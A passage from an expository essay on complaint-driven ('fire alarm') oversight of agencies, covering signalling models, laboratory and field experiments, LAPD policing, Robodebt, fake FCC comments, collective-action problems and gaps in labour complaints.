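The protection in the last case is fragile, because with an expected penalty of 0.09 the complainant would lie and the overseer would accept. It also guards only against false claims of "better". With an expected penalty of 0.1, neither kind of complainant would profit from such a claim, so she can be certain that "better" is true. But a complainant at 0.1 would still call a proposal at 0.5 "worse", since blocking it gains him 0.3. The expected penalty would have to reach 0.6 to deter every false claim of "worse". On her beliefs, about 22 percent of the proposals called "worse" would have been better for her, and she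 rejects those too unless the verifier appears.

Lupia and McCubbins don't specify a cost of inspection in the example, but adding one shows how an alarm can interfere with a patrol. Suppose that inspecting a proposal costs the overseer 0.03. With the proposal cost and no complainant, she would inspect, because seeing the proposal before deciding is worth about 0.043 to her. She would find that it is 0.1 and reject it. Once a complainant whom she mostly trusts has said "better", inspection is worth only about 0.008 to her, so she doesn't inspect, and the bad proposal passes. By her own beliefs, the complainant still makes her better off on average, but he makes her worse off when he is the delegate's ally and she takes him for a friend.

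### Rival complainants as verifiers

In the model, the verifier appears by chance, but in practice somebody has to do the checking. Lupia and McCubbins suggest that a legislature can set up a body to check claims, such as the GAO, or rely on competition. If another group would gain from exposing a lobbyist's false claim, the lobbyist has a reason to be careful with the facts. Members of Congress have little time and many lobbyists want it, so a lobbyist caught lying may not get another meeting.

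According to Lupia and McCubbins, a second complainant can serve as a verifier only if he knows the facts and either faces costs or penalties of his own or has preferences that the overseer knows conflict with the first complainant's. They compare legislatures by how many potential verifiers each supplies. In the United States the two chambers, their committees and the president compete to set the agenda, so an ordinary member hears from many informed rivals. Britain has far fewer, and Japan in 1994 fell in between. They add that a British backbencher who did learn something damaging could do little with it, because the party leadership had so much control over his career. They base the comparison on how the institutions are built and didn't measure what legislators in the three countries learned.

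Hearing from two rivals with opposite interests may teach the overseer nothing if they make opposite claims and neither can prove anything. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested this in a laboratory with 324 adults taking undergraduate classes. Participants answered mathematics questions with two possible answers, earning 50 cents for each correct choice and losing 50 cents for each wrong one. Before the group answered each question, two other participants saw the correct answer and each recommended an answer to the group. One of the two earned money when the group answered correctly, and the other earned money when it answered incorrectly. The group knew this but didn't know which was which.

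Rivalry alone tended not to improve people's answers over those of a control group that got no advice. It did help when both informants gave the true answer, apparently because listeners treated agreement as a sign of truth. This was a sensible rule in the experiment because the two informants rarely agreed on a false answer.

A $15 penalty for every lie raised the chance that an informant told the truth by 44 percent, and penalties of $5 and $1 did about as well, with no significant difference between the three. That last result is surprising, because an informant who wanted wrong answers could earn as much as $5.50 from a group of 11, so a $1 penalty often shouldn't have deterred him. Perhaps people dislike paying to lie more than the model assumes. If so, small penalties might deter more lying in real oversight than the arithmetic above suggests, though the experimenters caught every lie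 in these conditions, and few overseers could do that.

The results for verification are closer to the model's mathematics than to the usual intuition about it. In some rounds the experimenters replaced false statements with the correct answer, either every time or half the time, but did not penalize lying. Listeners did better because they saw corrected answers, but informants had nothing to lose by trying to lie and were not significantly more truthful. When informants also had to pay $1 or $2 if the experimenters caught them, they told the truth much more often.

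Boudreau and McCubbins also let the informants argue, giving each three chances to offer reasons. The informant who wanted wrong answers lied every time, yet listeners still chose better than the control group, probably because they could sometimes check reasons about a mathematics problem for themselves. Legislators can't check many complaints about policy this way. A legislator can read an argument that a gluten limit is too high and be no better able to judge whether it is.

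Other evidence is less encouraging for overseers who know little. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, found that competing testimony alone didn't bring unsophisticated people to the level of sophisticated ones. Margaret Kovera's *Expert Evidence* describes studies by Levett and Kovera in which an opposing expert criticised flawed research. Jurors became more sceptical of expert evidence in general, but no better at telling good research from bad. An overseer who reacted the same way would discount true complaints along with false ones.

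More verification may also fail to help if nobody punishes lying. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) studies a speaker who always wants the listener to say yes. The speaker can commit in advance to how often he will lie, much as an organisation might have a settled policy on what it tells regulators, and he faces no penalty when a lie is detected.

Suppose that a proposal is good for the overseer 30 percent of the time and that she accepts it if she thinks it is at least as likely to be good as bad. If she cannot detect lies, the speaker's best policy is to praise every good proposal and about 43 percent of the bad ones. Exactly half of the proposals he praises are then good, so she accepts them. Now suppose that she catches one lie in five. Praise that she has not caught as a lie is more believable, so the speaker can praise about 54 percent of the bad proposals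 and still persuade her. Exactly half of the uncaught praise is again true, and she is no better off than before.

With these numbers, she gains nothing until she can catch more than about 57 percent of lies. This conflicts with Lupia and McCubbins's result that verification always helps or at least does no harm, but they assume instead that the complainant is penalized when exposed and can't commit to a policy on lying. Min and Ederer find that better detection can hurt the listener when the speaker's commitment is weaker. An overseer who invests in checking complaints should therefore probably penalize the false ones she finds.

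An overseer can also inspect some claims and leave others. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, analyse a listener who hears a claim and then decides whether to pay to check it. In the equilibrium that is best for the listener, people with the strongest cases make precise and truthful claims, people with the weakest cases imitate them, and the listener checks these claims at random. Such checks are a small-scale form of police-patrol oversight, applied to the complaints themselves.

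### What the model leaves out

The game lasts one round, but real complainants often deal for years with the same overseer, who can learn from their record. Lupia and McCubbins partly allow for this by treating a lost reputation as a penalty. But someone who complains once in a lifetime, such as the woman made ill by bread, has no reputation to lose, so she is less believable in this respect than a trade association.

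The overseer also knows the penalty, the chance of verification, the cost of making a proposal and the odds that the complainant agrees with her. If she is wrong about any of these, she can confidently draw the wrong conclusion. In the third case of the example, she would have been right to trust the complainant if he had been what she thought he probably was. Lupia and McCubbins add a rule of thumb for deciding whether she pays attention to the complainant, and their analysis concentrates on the case in which she does.

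The model's most serious limitation as a theory of complaints is its assumption that the complainant already knows what the proposal will do and always sends a message. It therefore covers whether an overseer believes a complaint, but not the steps that lead from a harm to a complaint. It also leaves out honest mistakes, because Lupia and McCubbins treat any untrue statement as a lie. That does no harm when the speaker knows the truth. But suppose the woman is 70 percent sure that the gluten limit made her ill, and she would face an expected penalty of 0.1 if she turned out to be wrong. Her expected penalty for complaining honestly is then 0.03, and if the limit matters less to her than that, she will keep quiet. A penalty strong enough to keep lobbyists honest could therefore silence the people whose complaints the overseer would most like to hear.

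Bawn raised different objections in a comment published alongside the article. She welcomed the model as a step toward explaining how Congress designs accountability, but noted that it shows only the effects of a given set of institutions. A full account would also have to explain why Congress chooses them. The members who decide how easy it is to complain may not want every complaint to get through.

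Bawn's main criticism concerns who the complainants are. In the example, the complainant's ideal is either the overseer's or the delegate's, so he is never more extreme than both. She argues that in regulation the complainants are usually the winners and losers, such as polluters and the people who breathe the pollution. Legislators and agencies have to please both groups, so their ideals nearly always lie between those of the two. She also thinks Congress is more likely to know what these groups want than exactly what current policy does. Members can guess fairly well how strict the Sierra Club or the National Coal Association would like air-quality standards to be, but they may have much less idea how clean the air is under the present rules.

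Uncertainty about the status quo makes every message harder to use, because "better" and "worse" are comparisons with it. If the overseer doesn't know whether the status quo is at 0.2 or 0.4, she can't tell whether "better" means better than something quite bad for her or something close to her ideal.

Bawn's other point is that Congress knows these groups to be extreme, and this knowledge can help the overseer. Replace the complainant in the example with a group whose ideal everyone knows to be 1. When the delegate proposes 0.1, the group says "worse", because the proposal takes policy further from what it wants. The overseer knows that the group would say this only of proposals below 0.2, all of which are worse for her too. She rejects the proposal and gets −0.3 without any penalty or verifier. So a complainant whose bias she knows, and who wants policy to move the same way as she does,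 can protect her better than one she wrongly believes to be an ally. But the group doesn't protect her if the delegate overshoots. If the delegate proposes 0.9, the group says "better", she accepts, and she ends up 0.4 from her ideal instead of 0.3.

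## Why a complaint may not lead to the right correction

A group with a well-known bias can still be a useful complainant when the overseer is judging a single proposal. But most delegates make thousands of decisions, and the complainants' bias then determines which mistakes the overseer hears about.

### Clients report only the mistakes that hurt them

If an immigration office wrongly turns someone away, that person has a strong reason to complain, but someone it wrongly admits has a strong reason to keep quiet. Cameron and Gordon compare this with students, who go to the professor when a teaching assistant marks them too low but not when the mark is too high.

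Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, models officials who grant or refuse benefits. Half of the applicants deserve the benefit. The official studies each case but sometimes gets it wrong. Applicants know whether they deserve the benefit and decide whether to complain. The overseer then investigates some of the cases, and if it finds a mistake, it corrects the decision and penalizes the official. Because complaining takes a little effort and investigations are always right, nobody in the model complains about a fair refusal. Complaints are therefore more reliable in the model than in real life.

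Suppose the official judges 80 percent of cases correctly. Out of 100 applicants, she wrongly refuses 10 and wrongly approves 10. The 10 people she wrongly refused all complain. Nobody complains about the 10 wrongful approvals, which are among 50 approvals in total. If the overseer investigates every complaint and one approval in five, it investigates 20 cases and corrects 12 mistakes: all 10 wrongful refusals and two of the wrongful approvals.

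This plan gives the official a reason to be dishonest. When her evidence suggests that an applicant doesn't deserve the benefit, there is a 20 percent chance that the evidence is wrong. If she refuses, she runs a 20 percent risk of a complaint, an investigation and a penalty. If she approves, there is an 80 percent chance that she is making a mistake, but the overseer would catch it only one time in five, so her risk of a penalty is 16 percent. An official who mainly wants to stay out of trouble will approve. A harsher penalty won't change her mind, because it raises the expected penalty for both choices in the same proportion.

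The overseer can give the official a reason to be honest by investigating fewer complaints and more approvals. If the cost of investigating rises with the square of the chance of investigation, the best plan that keeps her honest is to investigate about 95 percent of complaints and 24 percent of approvals, which makes both risks 19 percent. The overseer then ignores some complaints that it knows are true, makes about 21 investigations instead of 20, and corrects slightly fewer mistakes. This loss is tiny, but it grows when the official is less accurate. If she were right only 60 percent of the time, the overseer would have to ignore about a fifth of the complaints.

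Officials can also protect themselves by waiting. Under the original plan, the official would refuse honestly if she took long enough to become 84 percent sure, because refusing would then carry a 16 percent risk and approving would carry a risk of nearly 17 percent. Prendergast concludes that slow decisions and unanswered complaints can be an overseer's best response to biased complainants, although people usually take them as signs of a badly run office.

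He also argues that the problem is inherent in the work officials are given. If patients only asked for treatment that was worth its cost, a health insurer wouldn't need anyone to approve it. Overseers use officials where they can't trust clients to choose for themselves, and in those cases they can't trust clients to report every mistake either. The argument is weaker if officials care about more than avoiding penalties. An official who takes pride in catching fraud might refuse the applicant despite the extra risk.

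### What complaints did to policing in Los Angeles

*Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) describes an overseer that gave complaints more weight and then less. In the late 1990s it emerged that members of an anti-gang squad in the Los Angeles Police Department had committed serious crimes, including a bank robbery and the theft of cocaine from an evidence room. From 1998 the department's internal affairs division took up every complaint against an officer. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 9,244 in 2000. Before the change, the department had removed an average of 13 officers a year, and in 1998 it dismissed 60. An officer with an open complaint couldn't be promoted or transferred, and the average investigation in 1999 took almost nine months.

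By 2002 arrests per crime had fallen by 40 percent. Officers called what they were doing "drive and wave". Narcotics arrests, which often depend on an officer noticing the crime and choosing to step in, fell by 44 percent between 1998 and 2001. In November 2002, because the backlog of complaints had become unmanageable, the department let commanders dismiss those they thought frivolous. By 2006 arrests per crime had returned to their 1998 level.

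A scandal can change policing in other ways, for example by making the public less willing to help. But the department didn't publicize the 2002 change, so a shift in public attitudes probably doesn't explain the recovery. The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which polices neighbouring areas, had no comparable fall or rise, even at nine stations surrounded by the city force's territory. Prendergast is more cautious about the effect on crime. Homicides rose by 49 percent in the city force's area from 1998 to 2002 and didn't rise in the sheriff's area, but the two areas had different trends beforehand.

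Fewer arrests aren't necessarily a loss, since some arrests depend on force that officers had no right to use. After 2002, use of force per crime rose by 35 percent and street stops by 70 percent, so the strict system may have prevented some abuse as well as some police work.

Prendergast argues that the reform gave suspects a stronger voice but left victims' as weak as before. A suspect knows when an officer has hit him, but a burglary victim can't easily tell whether the police tried to solve the case, because only about a fifth of serious crimes lead to an arrest anyway. Of the 71 complaints of neglect of duty that the department upheld in early 2005, only nine concerned a failure to investigate properly. An officer can therefore avoid trouble by avoiding suspects. Body cameras may not help, since they make suspects' complaints easier to prove but do little for victims. Prendergast suggests,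 among other things, that the department inspect unsolved cases at random, which would be a form of police-patrol oversight.

The department became less strict about far more than frivolous complaints. Its figures for the last quarters of 2006 to 2008 include 2,095 complaints of discrimination, racial profiling, unauthorized force and discourtesy, nearly all from the public. It upheld 41 of them, and none of the 150 about racial profiling. Over the same period it upheld 87 percent of complaints about avoidable car crashes, which usually came from the department itself. Many of the public's complaints may have been false or impossible to prove, but someone who had suffered one of these abuses had almost no chance of a remedy.

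### Complaining too often

Complainants can weaken an alarm by using it too often, even if they never lie. Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec show this with a model of American appeals courts in *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2014). A lower court rules on a case, and a judge who disagrees can write a dissent, which takes effort. The higher court sees the ruling and whether anybody dissented, and decides whether the case is worth the work of reviewing. If it reviews the case, it learns the facts and can reverse the ruling. A judge gains nothing by dissenting from a ruling that the higher court would uphold, so every dissent in the model is a true alarm.

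In a simplified example, a wrong ruling does the higher court between 0 and 0.6 of harm, and a review costs it between 0 and 1, with every value in each range equally likely. The higher court reviews a case when the harm it expects is larger than the cost. If the judge dissents only when the harm is above 0.4, a dissent signals an average harm of 0.5, and the higher court reviews half of those cases. If she dissents from every wrong ruling, the average falls to 0.3 and the higher court reviews only 30 percent of them. The most harmful rulings are then less likely to be reviewed, so the lower court may make more of them.

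Judges with extreme views dissent from more rulings, so the higher court pays less attention to each of their dissents. Beim and colleagues find that even a judge who shares the higher court's preferences exactly would dissent too often. She considers each ruling separately and doesn't take into account that objecting to small errors makes the higher court pay less attention when she warns of large ones. The lower court complies most when the judge dissents often enough to pose a threat but rarely enough that the higher court still takes her dissents seriously.

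In the model, a judge can only dissent or stay silent. Real dissents run to many pages, so they could avoid some of this problem by explaining how bad the error was. But a judge who wants a review has a reason to call every error grave.

Some evidence from the same courts fits the theory. Three judges picked at random hear each case, and the full court votes to rehear about 1 percent of cases. In *Judicial dissents from ideological allies in lower court cases are more likely*, Beim (2015) reports that the chance of a rehearing is 3 percent when the dissenter is an ideological opponent of the other two judges and 17 percent when the dissenter is their ally. The full court may treat an ally's dissent as a stronger signal, as the theory predicts, or allies may dissent only from rulings so bad that the full court would have noticed them anyway.

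### Complaints that the overseer can check

Voters usually can't learn the facts for themselves, as the judges in that model can by reviewing a case. Cameron and Gordon ask what voters can learn from alarms about politicians. The two main complainants are a rival candidate, who wants voters to think badly of the politician, and an interest group, which wants one policy whatever the circumstances. If voters can't check what either says, they learn nothing, because the rival would call every decision a mistake and the group would call every decision it dislikes a mistake. Without proof, voters should believe only a complainant they know to be neutral.

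Evidence that voters can easily check makes alarms informative, but it can also distort what politicians do. Suppose a politician of limited skill thinks a new programme is the right choice, and such judgements of hers are correct 60 percent of the time. Her rival gets proof of a mistake half the time when the mistake is a new programme, but only a quarter of the time when it is doing nothing. If she backs the programme, her risk of exposure is 20 percent (0.4 times 0.5). If she does nothing, she is more likely to be wrong, but the risk is only 15 percent (0.6 times 0.25). To limit that risk, she does nothing, and voters are worse off on average for that decision, though they do get some help in telling skilled politicians from unskilled ones.

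In the model, the distortion disappears if the policymaker can publicize her successes as easily as her rival publicizes her failures. It may persist if the complainant is an interest group, because when she adopts the group's favourite policy and it fails, neither she nor the group wants voters to find out.

### False complaints in bulk

An overseer with no time to check complaints may count them instead, but large numbers are easy to fake. In 2017 the U.S. Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million comments. In 2021 the New York Attorney General reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal that produced about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had never agreed to comment. A college student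 who opposed repeal had used software to send more than 7 million under invented names.

The Commission repealed the rules at the end of 2017. The fakes may not have affected this decision, because an American agency has to answer the arguments in the comments but doesn't have to count votes. Genuine mass comments often contain few arguments. De Figueiredo and Stiglitz (2015) report in *Democratic Rulemaking* that many are form letters that interest groups supply, and that most observers think the great majority of citizens' comments don't help agencies. They also describe a study of comments on a financial privacy rule, in which few individual commenters understood the difference between the rule and the law behind it.

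A fake campaign can do more damage when it reaches elected politicians. Bellodi found that members of Congress were more likely to criticize an agency on social media, contact it privately or call its officials to testify when large numbers of people or interest groups from their own districts opposed a rule. If members respond to numbers, anyone who can invent constituents can set off an alarm. Even without fakes, counting by district favours harms concentrated in a few places. A rule that 5,000 people in one district oppose could get more attention than a rule that 43,500 people oppose, if those people are spread evenly across the 435 districts, with 100 in each.

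Language models make the copies harder to spot. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used an early model to write roughly 1,000 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health care for people on low incomes. He submitted them on the federal government's website, where they made up more than half of the comments, and then withdrew them. People he asked to tell them from human comments did no better than chance.

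Similar methods have since moved from experiments into politics. In 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving tens of thousands of opposing messages. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that more than 20,000 of them had come through a company that sells an AI-powered lobbying platform. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, a few said they hadn't written anything. Their replies don't show how many messages were sent without consent, since many people may have agreed to send machine-written text.

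A machine-written complaint can be true. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that by late 2024 language models had helped write roughly 18 percent of the text in complaints to the American consumer finance regulator. Many of these people probably had a real dispute with a bank and wanted help describing it. An overseer that discarded everything a model seemed to have written would lose their complaints along with the fakes. Checking that the sender exists and stands by the complaint would be fairer, but it takes staff time, and saving staff time was much of the reason to rely on complaints.

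### Overseers who don't act

Even when a complaint is true and the overseer believes it, somebody still has to read the rule, prepare a challenge and argue with the agency's experts. Hall and Miler, in *What Happens After the Alarm* (2008), ask why any legislator would bother, since the work is hard and voters who like the result may thank the agency instead. They answer that lobbyists do part of the work. A group that has raised an alarm gives information and help to legislators who already agree with it, which makes it easier for them to step in.

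Hall and Miler tested this on a fight over air quality. In late 1996 the EPA proposed tighter limits on smog and soot, which were expected to help children with asthma but cost heavy industry a great deal. Hall and Miler interviewed lobbyists on the issue and compared whom the groups had lobbied with which legislators then challenged or defended the agency. Friendly legislators intervened more when lobbyists worked with them more. This lobbying worked for both public interest and private groups, but the private groups had an advantage that their campaign contributions didn't explain.

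This evidence comes from one fight, and lobbyists may have chosen to help the legislators who were most likely to act anyway. Private groups' advantage in Congress also didn't stop President Clinton from approving the new limits in June 1997. Still, the finding suggests that two groups can raise equally accurate alarms and get different amounts of help from Congress because one can supply more staff work afterwards.

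Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, shows how having several overseers can make the problem worse, even though a complaint that one ignores could reach another. In his model, two legislative committees want the same thing from an agency, and whatever one learns, the other learns too, so each would like the other to do the work. This applies to both police patrols and fire alarms, as long as oversight takes time or resources that a committee could use elsewhere.

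Suppose that learning the truth about an agency is worth $1,000 to each of two committees, and that an inquiry costs $245 and succeeds half the time. If one committee investigates, the other can raise the chance of success from 50 to 75 percent by joining in. That is worth $250 to it, so both investigate. Now suppose that better methods raise the success rate of a single inquiry to 60 percent. A second inquiry would raise the chance from 60 to 84 percent, which is worth only $240, so one committee drops out. The chance of learning the truth falls from 75 to 60 percent, and the committees' combined gain after costs falls from $1,010 to $955.

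Small changes in these numbers would reverse the result, and Gailmard also finds conditions under which committees do as much oversight as they jointly want. His argument doesn't depend on the overseers disagreeing. When they do disagree, they face another problem that no amount of effort would solve.

### Gridlock

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the House wants policy at 0.4 and the Senate wants it at 0.6. An agency that wants 0.9 sets the policy at 0.6. A complainant tells the House that the policy is much too high. He is right, the House believes him, and it passes a bill to bring the policy down to 0.5. The Senate already has exactly what it wants, so it rejects this bill and would reject any other.

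The agency could have chosen any point between 0.4 and 0.6 with the same result, because raising the policy would move it further from what the House wants and lowering it would move it further from what the Senate wants. An alarm can work outside that range. If the agency had chosen 0.7, both chambers would have preferred 0.6 and could have passed a law to bring it down. But if the president wants 0.75 and Congress can't override a veto, the agency is safe from correction anywhere between 0.4 and 0.75. Requiring another body's consent can widen the range but never narrow it.

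Drift inside this range may produce no complaints, because people who know that Congress can't act have little reason to write to it. The House can still put pressure on the agency's leaders, but it can't force a correction by law, however good the evidence is.

### A success and a failure

Complaints worked well in a field experiment in China, where thousands of large factories have monitors that measure the pollution in their smoke and waste water, and the public can see the readings online. Buntaine and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, had volunteers watch for factories that broke the legal limits and complain about them. The researchers randomly chose which factories faced complaints and whether the volunteers complained privately or in public posts to the regulator on the social network Weibo.

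Violations fell by about 60 percent at factories that faced public complaints, while private complaints had a much smaller effect. The researchers also randomly added likes and shares to some of the public complaint posts, and regulators put more effort into those cases. Factories that received no complaints didn't pollute more to offset the reduction.

The experiment made several steps of a complaint unusually easy. The monitors had already found the harm and its source, so the volunteers didn't need to fall ill and work out why. A regulator could check the complaint against the same readings. The law set a clear limit, so nobody had to decide what the rule ought to be. The results are good evidence that complaints can get a regulator to act under these conditions, but they don't show how often people would complain if researchers hadn't recruited them.

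Many people complained about Australia's Robodebt scheme, but it took years to correct. From 2016 the government used an automated system to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. The system spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a man earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for six months, lost his job, and then correctly reported no income while he received benefits. His yearly income was 26,000 dollars, so the system counted 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, including those in which he had earned nothing. The government then told him that he owed it money, and he had to find old payslips to prove that he didn't.

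People noticed at once because they received a demand for money, and they knew whom to blame. Complaints were in the national news by January 2017. In March 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaged income alone couldn't prove a debt. An appeal would have put the question before a higher body, but the government didn't appeal and kept using the method. That April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the government, asked for clearer letters and better support but left the averaging in place.

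The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when the Federal Court declared a debt calculated that way invalid. In May 2020 it announced that it would repay about 720 million dollars on some 470,000 debts. The first wave of complaints had come nearly three years before the method ended and more than three years before the government promised refunds.

These complaints had little of the bias that Prendergast describes. Many of the complainants were right, and a tribunal had agreed with some of them. But the body that received the complaints had designed the scheme and expected large savings from it. In 2023 a royal commission reported that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the law. The government could also settle individual cases without changing the method. When a woman challenged her debt in the Federal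 Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, leaving the court no debt to rule on.

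## Diffuse harms and people who cannot complain

Robodebt's victims at least got a letter, but many people are harmed without being told. An electricity company that overcharges 500,000 households by $16 a year takes $8 million a year, and hardly any of them will notice. A customer who did would probably not spend an evening writing to the regulator over $16.

### Why small losses draw few complaints

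The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group with a common interest usually won't act on it, even if every member would gain. Each member bears the whole burden of their own effort but gets only a small share of what it achieves.

Suppose a decision costs 1,000 people $20 each, a single complaint would get it reversed, and a good complaint takes $100 worth of somebody's time. The victims together would gain $20,000 for $100, but whoever writes the complaint would spend $100 to recover $20. If one firm had lost the whole $20,000, it would complain. Olson therefore expected small groups with large stakes to organise better than large groups with small ones, and an overseer who waits for complaints will hear mostly from the small groups.

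People may also stay quiet when their losses are large enough to justify complaining. If each victim loses $150 and a complaint costs $100, a victim gains $50 by complaining if nobody else will, but $150 by waiting if somebody else complains. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If the victims are all alike, can't coordinate, and each complain with the same probability, then in equilibrium complaining and waiting must be equally attractive. That happens when there is a two-in-three chance that nobody else will complain ($100 divided by $150). A lone victim always complains. With two victims, the chance that at least one complains is 56 percent, and with 1,000 it is 33 percent.

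Some large groups do organise. Olson argued that they attract members with benefits that outsiders can't get, and lobby on the side. The American Medical Association, for instance, gave doctors journals and help with malpractice suits. Customers who have each lost $16 rarely have an organisation like that to join.

The earlier example of 500 victims is one case of a general formula. Suppose a decision harms *m* people. Each of them notices the harm and traces it to the decision with chance *a*, and then complains with chance *c*. The chance of at least one complaint is:

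1 − (1 − *ac*)^*m*

With 1,000 victims and *c* at 1 percent, the chance of at least one complaint is about 99 percent if half of the victims trace the harm (*a* = 0.5). If only one in a thousand does (*a* = 0.001), the chance falls to about 1 percent. The decision would then have to harm about 460,000 people for the chance to be 99 percent again.

The formula keeps *c* fixed, although the volunteer's dilemma gives a reason to expect *c* to fall as *m* rises. Like the earlier example, it also assumes that the victims' chances are independent. Suppose there is an even chance that a newspaper explains where the harm came from. Half of the victims trace the harm if it does, and none do otherwise. On average *a* is 0.25, for which the formula gives a 92 percent chance of a complaint. The true chance is just under 50 percent, because nobody complains unless the newspaper explains the harm.

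One complaint is also rarely enough to prompt an investigation. With *a* at 0.5, the overseer should expect about five complaints from the 1,000 victims. If its staff look into a problem only after ten people complain, the chance that they look into this one is about 3 percent. Legislators respond selectively to complaints and may well want more than ten.

### Victims who fear reprisals

Labour law is useful for studying missing complaints because researchers can survey workers and find violations that nobody reported. The agencies that enforce wage and safety laws rely on complaints much as Congress does, although employers aren't the government's delegates.

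Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026), in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, surveyed American retail and food-service workers and found that 38 percent had experienced violations of labour standards. For 31 percent, the violations were serious, involving the minimum wage, overtime or unpaid working time. Of the workers with violations, 26.5 percent complained, mostly to management, and only 1.4 percent went to a state or federal agency. At those rates, 3,800 of every 10,000 workers experience violations and about 53 report them to an agency.

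That 1.4 percent is an estimate of *ac* in the formula. If 20 workers in a shop have violations and their decisions are independent, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one of them will complain to the government. With 500 affected workers, a complaint is nearly certain. Independence is doubtful here too, since workers with the same manager are likely to share a fear of him.

Fear of retaliation is a large part of the explanation, and Weil and colleagues attribute the gap between violations and complaints to it. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Occupational Enforcement* (2024) reports that more than 22 percent of American workers say they would not report unsafe conditions for fear of retaliation by their employer. The law forbids such retaliation, but a worker usually has to file a complaint to benefit from that protection. A worker fired for reporting a safety hazard has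 30 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which also handles complaints about the hazards themselves.

Fear matters more when it is greatest in the worst workplaces, which would otherwise produce most of the complaints. Schneider, Kuhlman and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance and the Complaint Gap*, surveyed 980 workers at 98 of the largest service firms in California and concluded that those with the most troubling conditions are often the most afraid to use their rights. Weil (2010), in *Improving Workplace Conditions Through Strategic Enforcement*, told the federal Wage and Hour Division much the same about the industries that break the law most. He attributed workers' silence to immigration status, ignorance of the law and fear of losing their jobs.

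Complaint counts can mislead an agency when victims are afraid to complain. In a made-up example, employers in one industry underpay 10 percent of workers, and 3 percent of those workers complain. In another, employers underpay 50 percent, but the workers are more frightened and only 0.4 percent of the victims complain. The agency gets 30 complaints per 10,000 workers from the first industry and 20 from the second, so it sends more investigators to the first, where underpayment is less common.

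In *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, David Weil and Amanda Pyles used data on the federal wage and safety laws to test whether complaints follow violations. They report that complaint rates varied greatly between industries, and that differences in compliance explained only a small part of the variation. Some link exists, so an agency does better by following complaints than by ignoring them, but a low complaint rate is poor evidence that employers are obeying the law. In his 2010 report, Weil therefore advised the Division to give priority to industries whose workers are particularly unlikely to complain.

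Unions seem to help workers complain. Weil and colleagues found that unionization is associated with an eight-fold increase in the rate of complaints to the government. Weil had argued earlier that anyone who represents workers has to solve Olson's problem, since a worker who gets the ventilation repaired improves the air for everybody but takes the risk alone. The representative also has to make it easier for a worker to use her rights, mainly by protecting her from discrimination by her employer. The eight-fold figure fits this account, though workers bold enough to form a union may also be more willing to complain.

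### Victims without knowledge or access

Protection from reprisals doesn't help someone who doesn't know that she can complain, or who finds the process too hard. In November 2018 the US Postal Service moved its workers' discrimination complaints from phone and mail to a mainly online system. According to *The limits of using grievance procedures to combat workplace discrimination*, the number of complaints with at least one allegation of sex discrimination then rose by about 40 percent, mostly in counties with above-median broadband access. Discrimination is unlikely to have jumped just in those counties, so many workers there had probably had grievances before and not filed them. The new system made complaining easier for those workers but helped people with poor connections much less.

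Unequal access can also change how well delegates treat people before anyone complains. Slough (2022), in *Squeaky Wheels and Inequality in Bureaucratic Service Provision*, models an official who decides how hard to work for an applicant, an applicant who may complain if she gets nothing, and a politician who decides how closely to check the official's work. The politician checks more closely after a complaint, but complaining is harder for some people because they live further away, have less schooling or don't know the procedures.

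In an example with invented numbers that fit the model, the politician corrects 12.5 percent of the official's failures when nobody complains and 37.5 percent when somebody does. Complaining therefore raises an applicant's chance of getting the service by 25 percentage points, and she will complain if a quarter of the service's value to her outweighs the trouble. The official doesn't want the politician to reverse his decisions, so he works harder for people he expects to complain. He serves 37.5 percent of them straight away, but only 12.5 percent of those who find complaining too much trouble. After the politician's corrections, 61 percent of the likely complainers have the service, compared with 23 percent of the others. Every complaint comes from the better-served group, so a politician who judged by complaints would conclude that this group had the problem.

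Slough looked for this kind of favouritism in Colombia. Twelve actresses phoned municipal offices across the country with questions about two national anti-poverty programmes. In each call, the actress was randomly assigned to use the vocabulary, greetings and phrasing of either a lower-class or a lower-middle-class woman. The offices answered 1,194 calls. Lower-class callers got some usable information half of the time. When Slough compared calls to the same office, lower-middle-class callers got it about 8 percentage points more often. Officials told about 10 percent of lower-class callers simply to come to the office, without saying what to bring, and were nearly 4 points less likely to tell lower-middle-class callers this. Complete and correct answers were rare for both groups, and Slough found no clear difference between them.

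Nobody complained during the experiment, so the link with complaints is indirect. Officials may have looked down on poorer callers, or thought that these callers would understand better in person. Slough's evidence against simple prejudice is that the gap disappeared where politicians were less likely to oversee the work, and appeared only in poorer municipalities, where she expected the two kinds of caller to differ most in their ability to complain. This argument is reasonable, but it compares places that could differ in other ways, and poverty was not randomly assigned.

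Slough also examined more than 440,000 complaints that public bodies in Bogotá received between January 2017 and June 2018. Richer districts filed more complaints per person, although their services were noticeably better. The figures are for whole districts, so they don't prove that richer individuals complained more.

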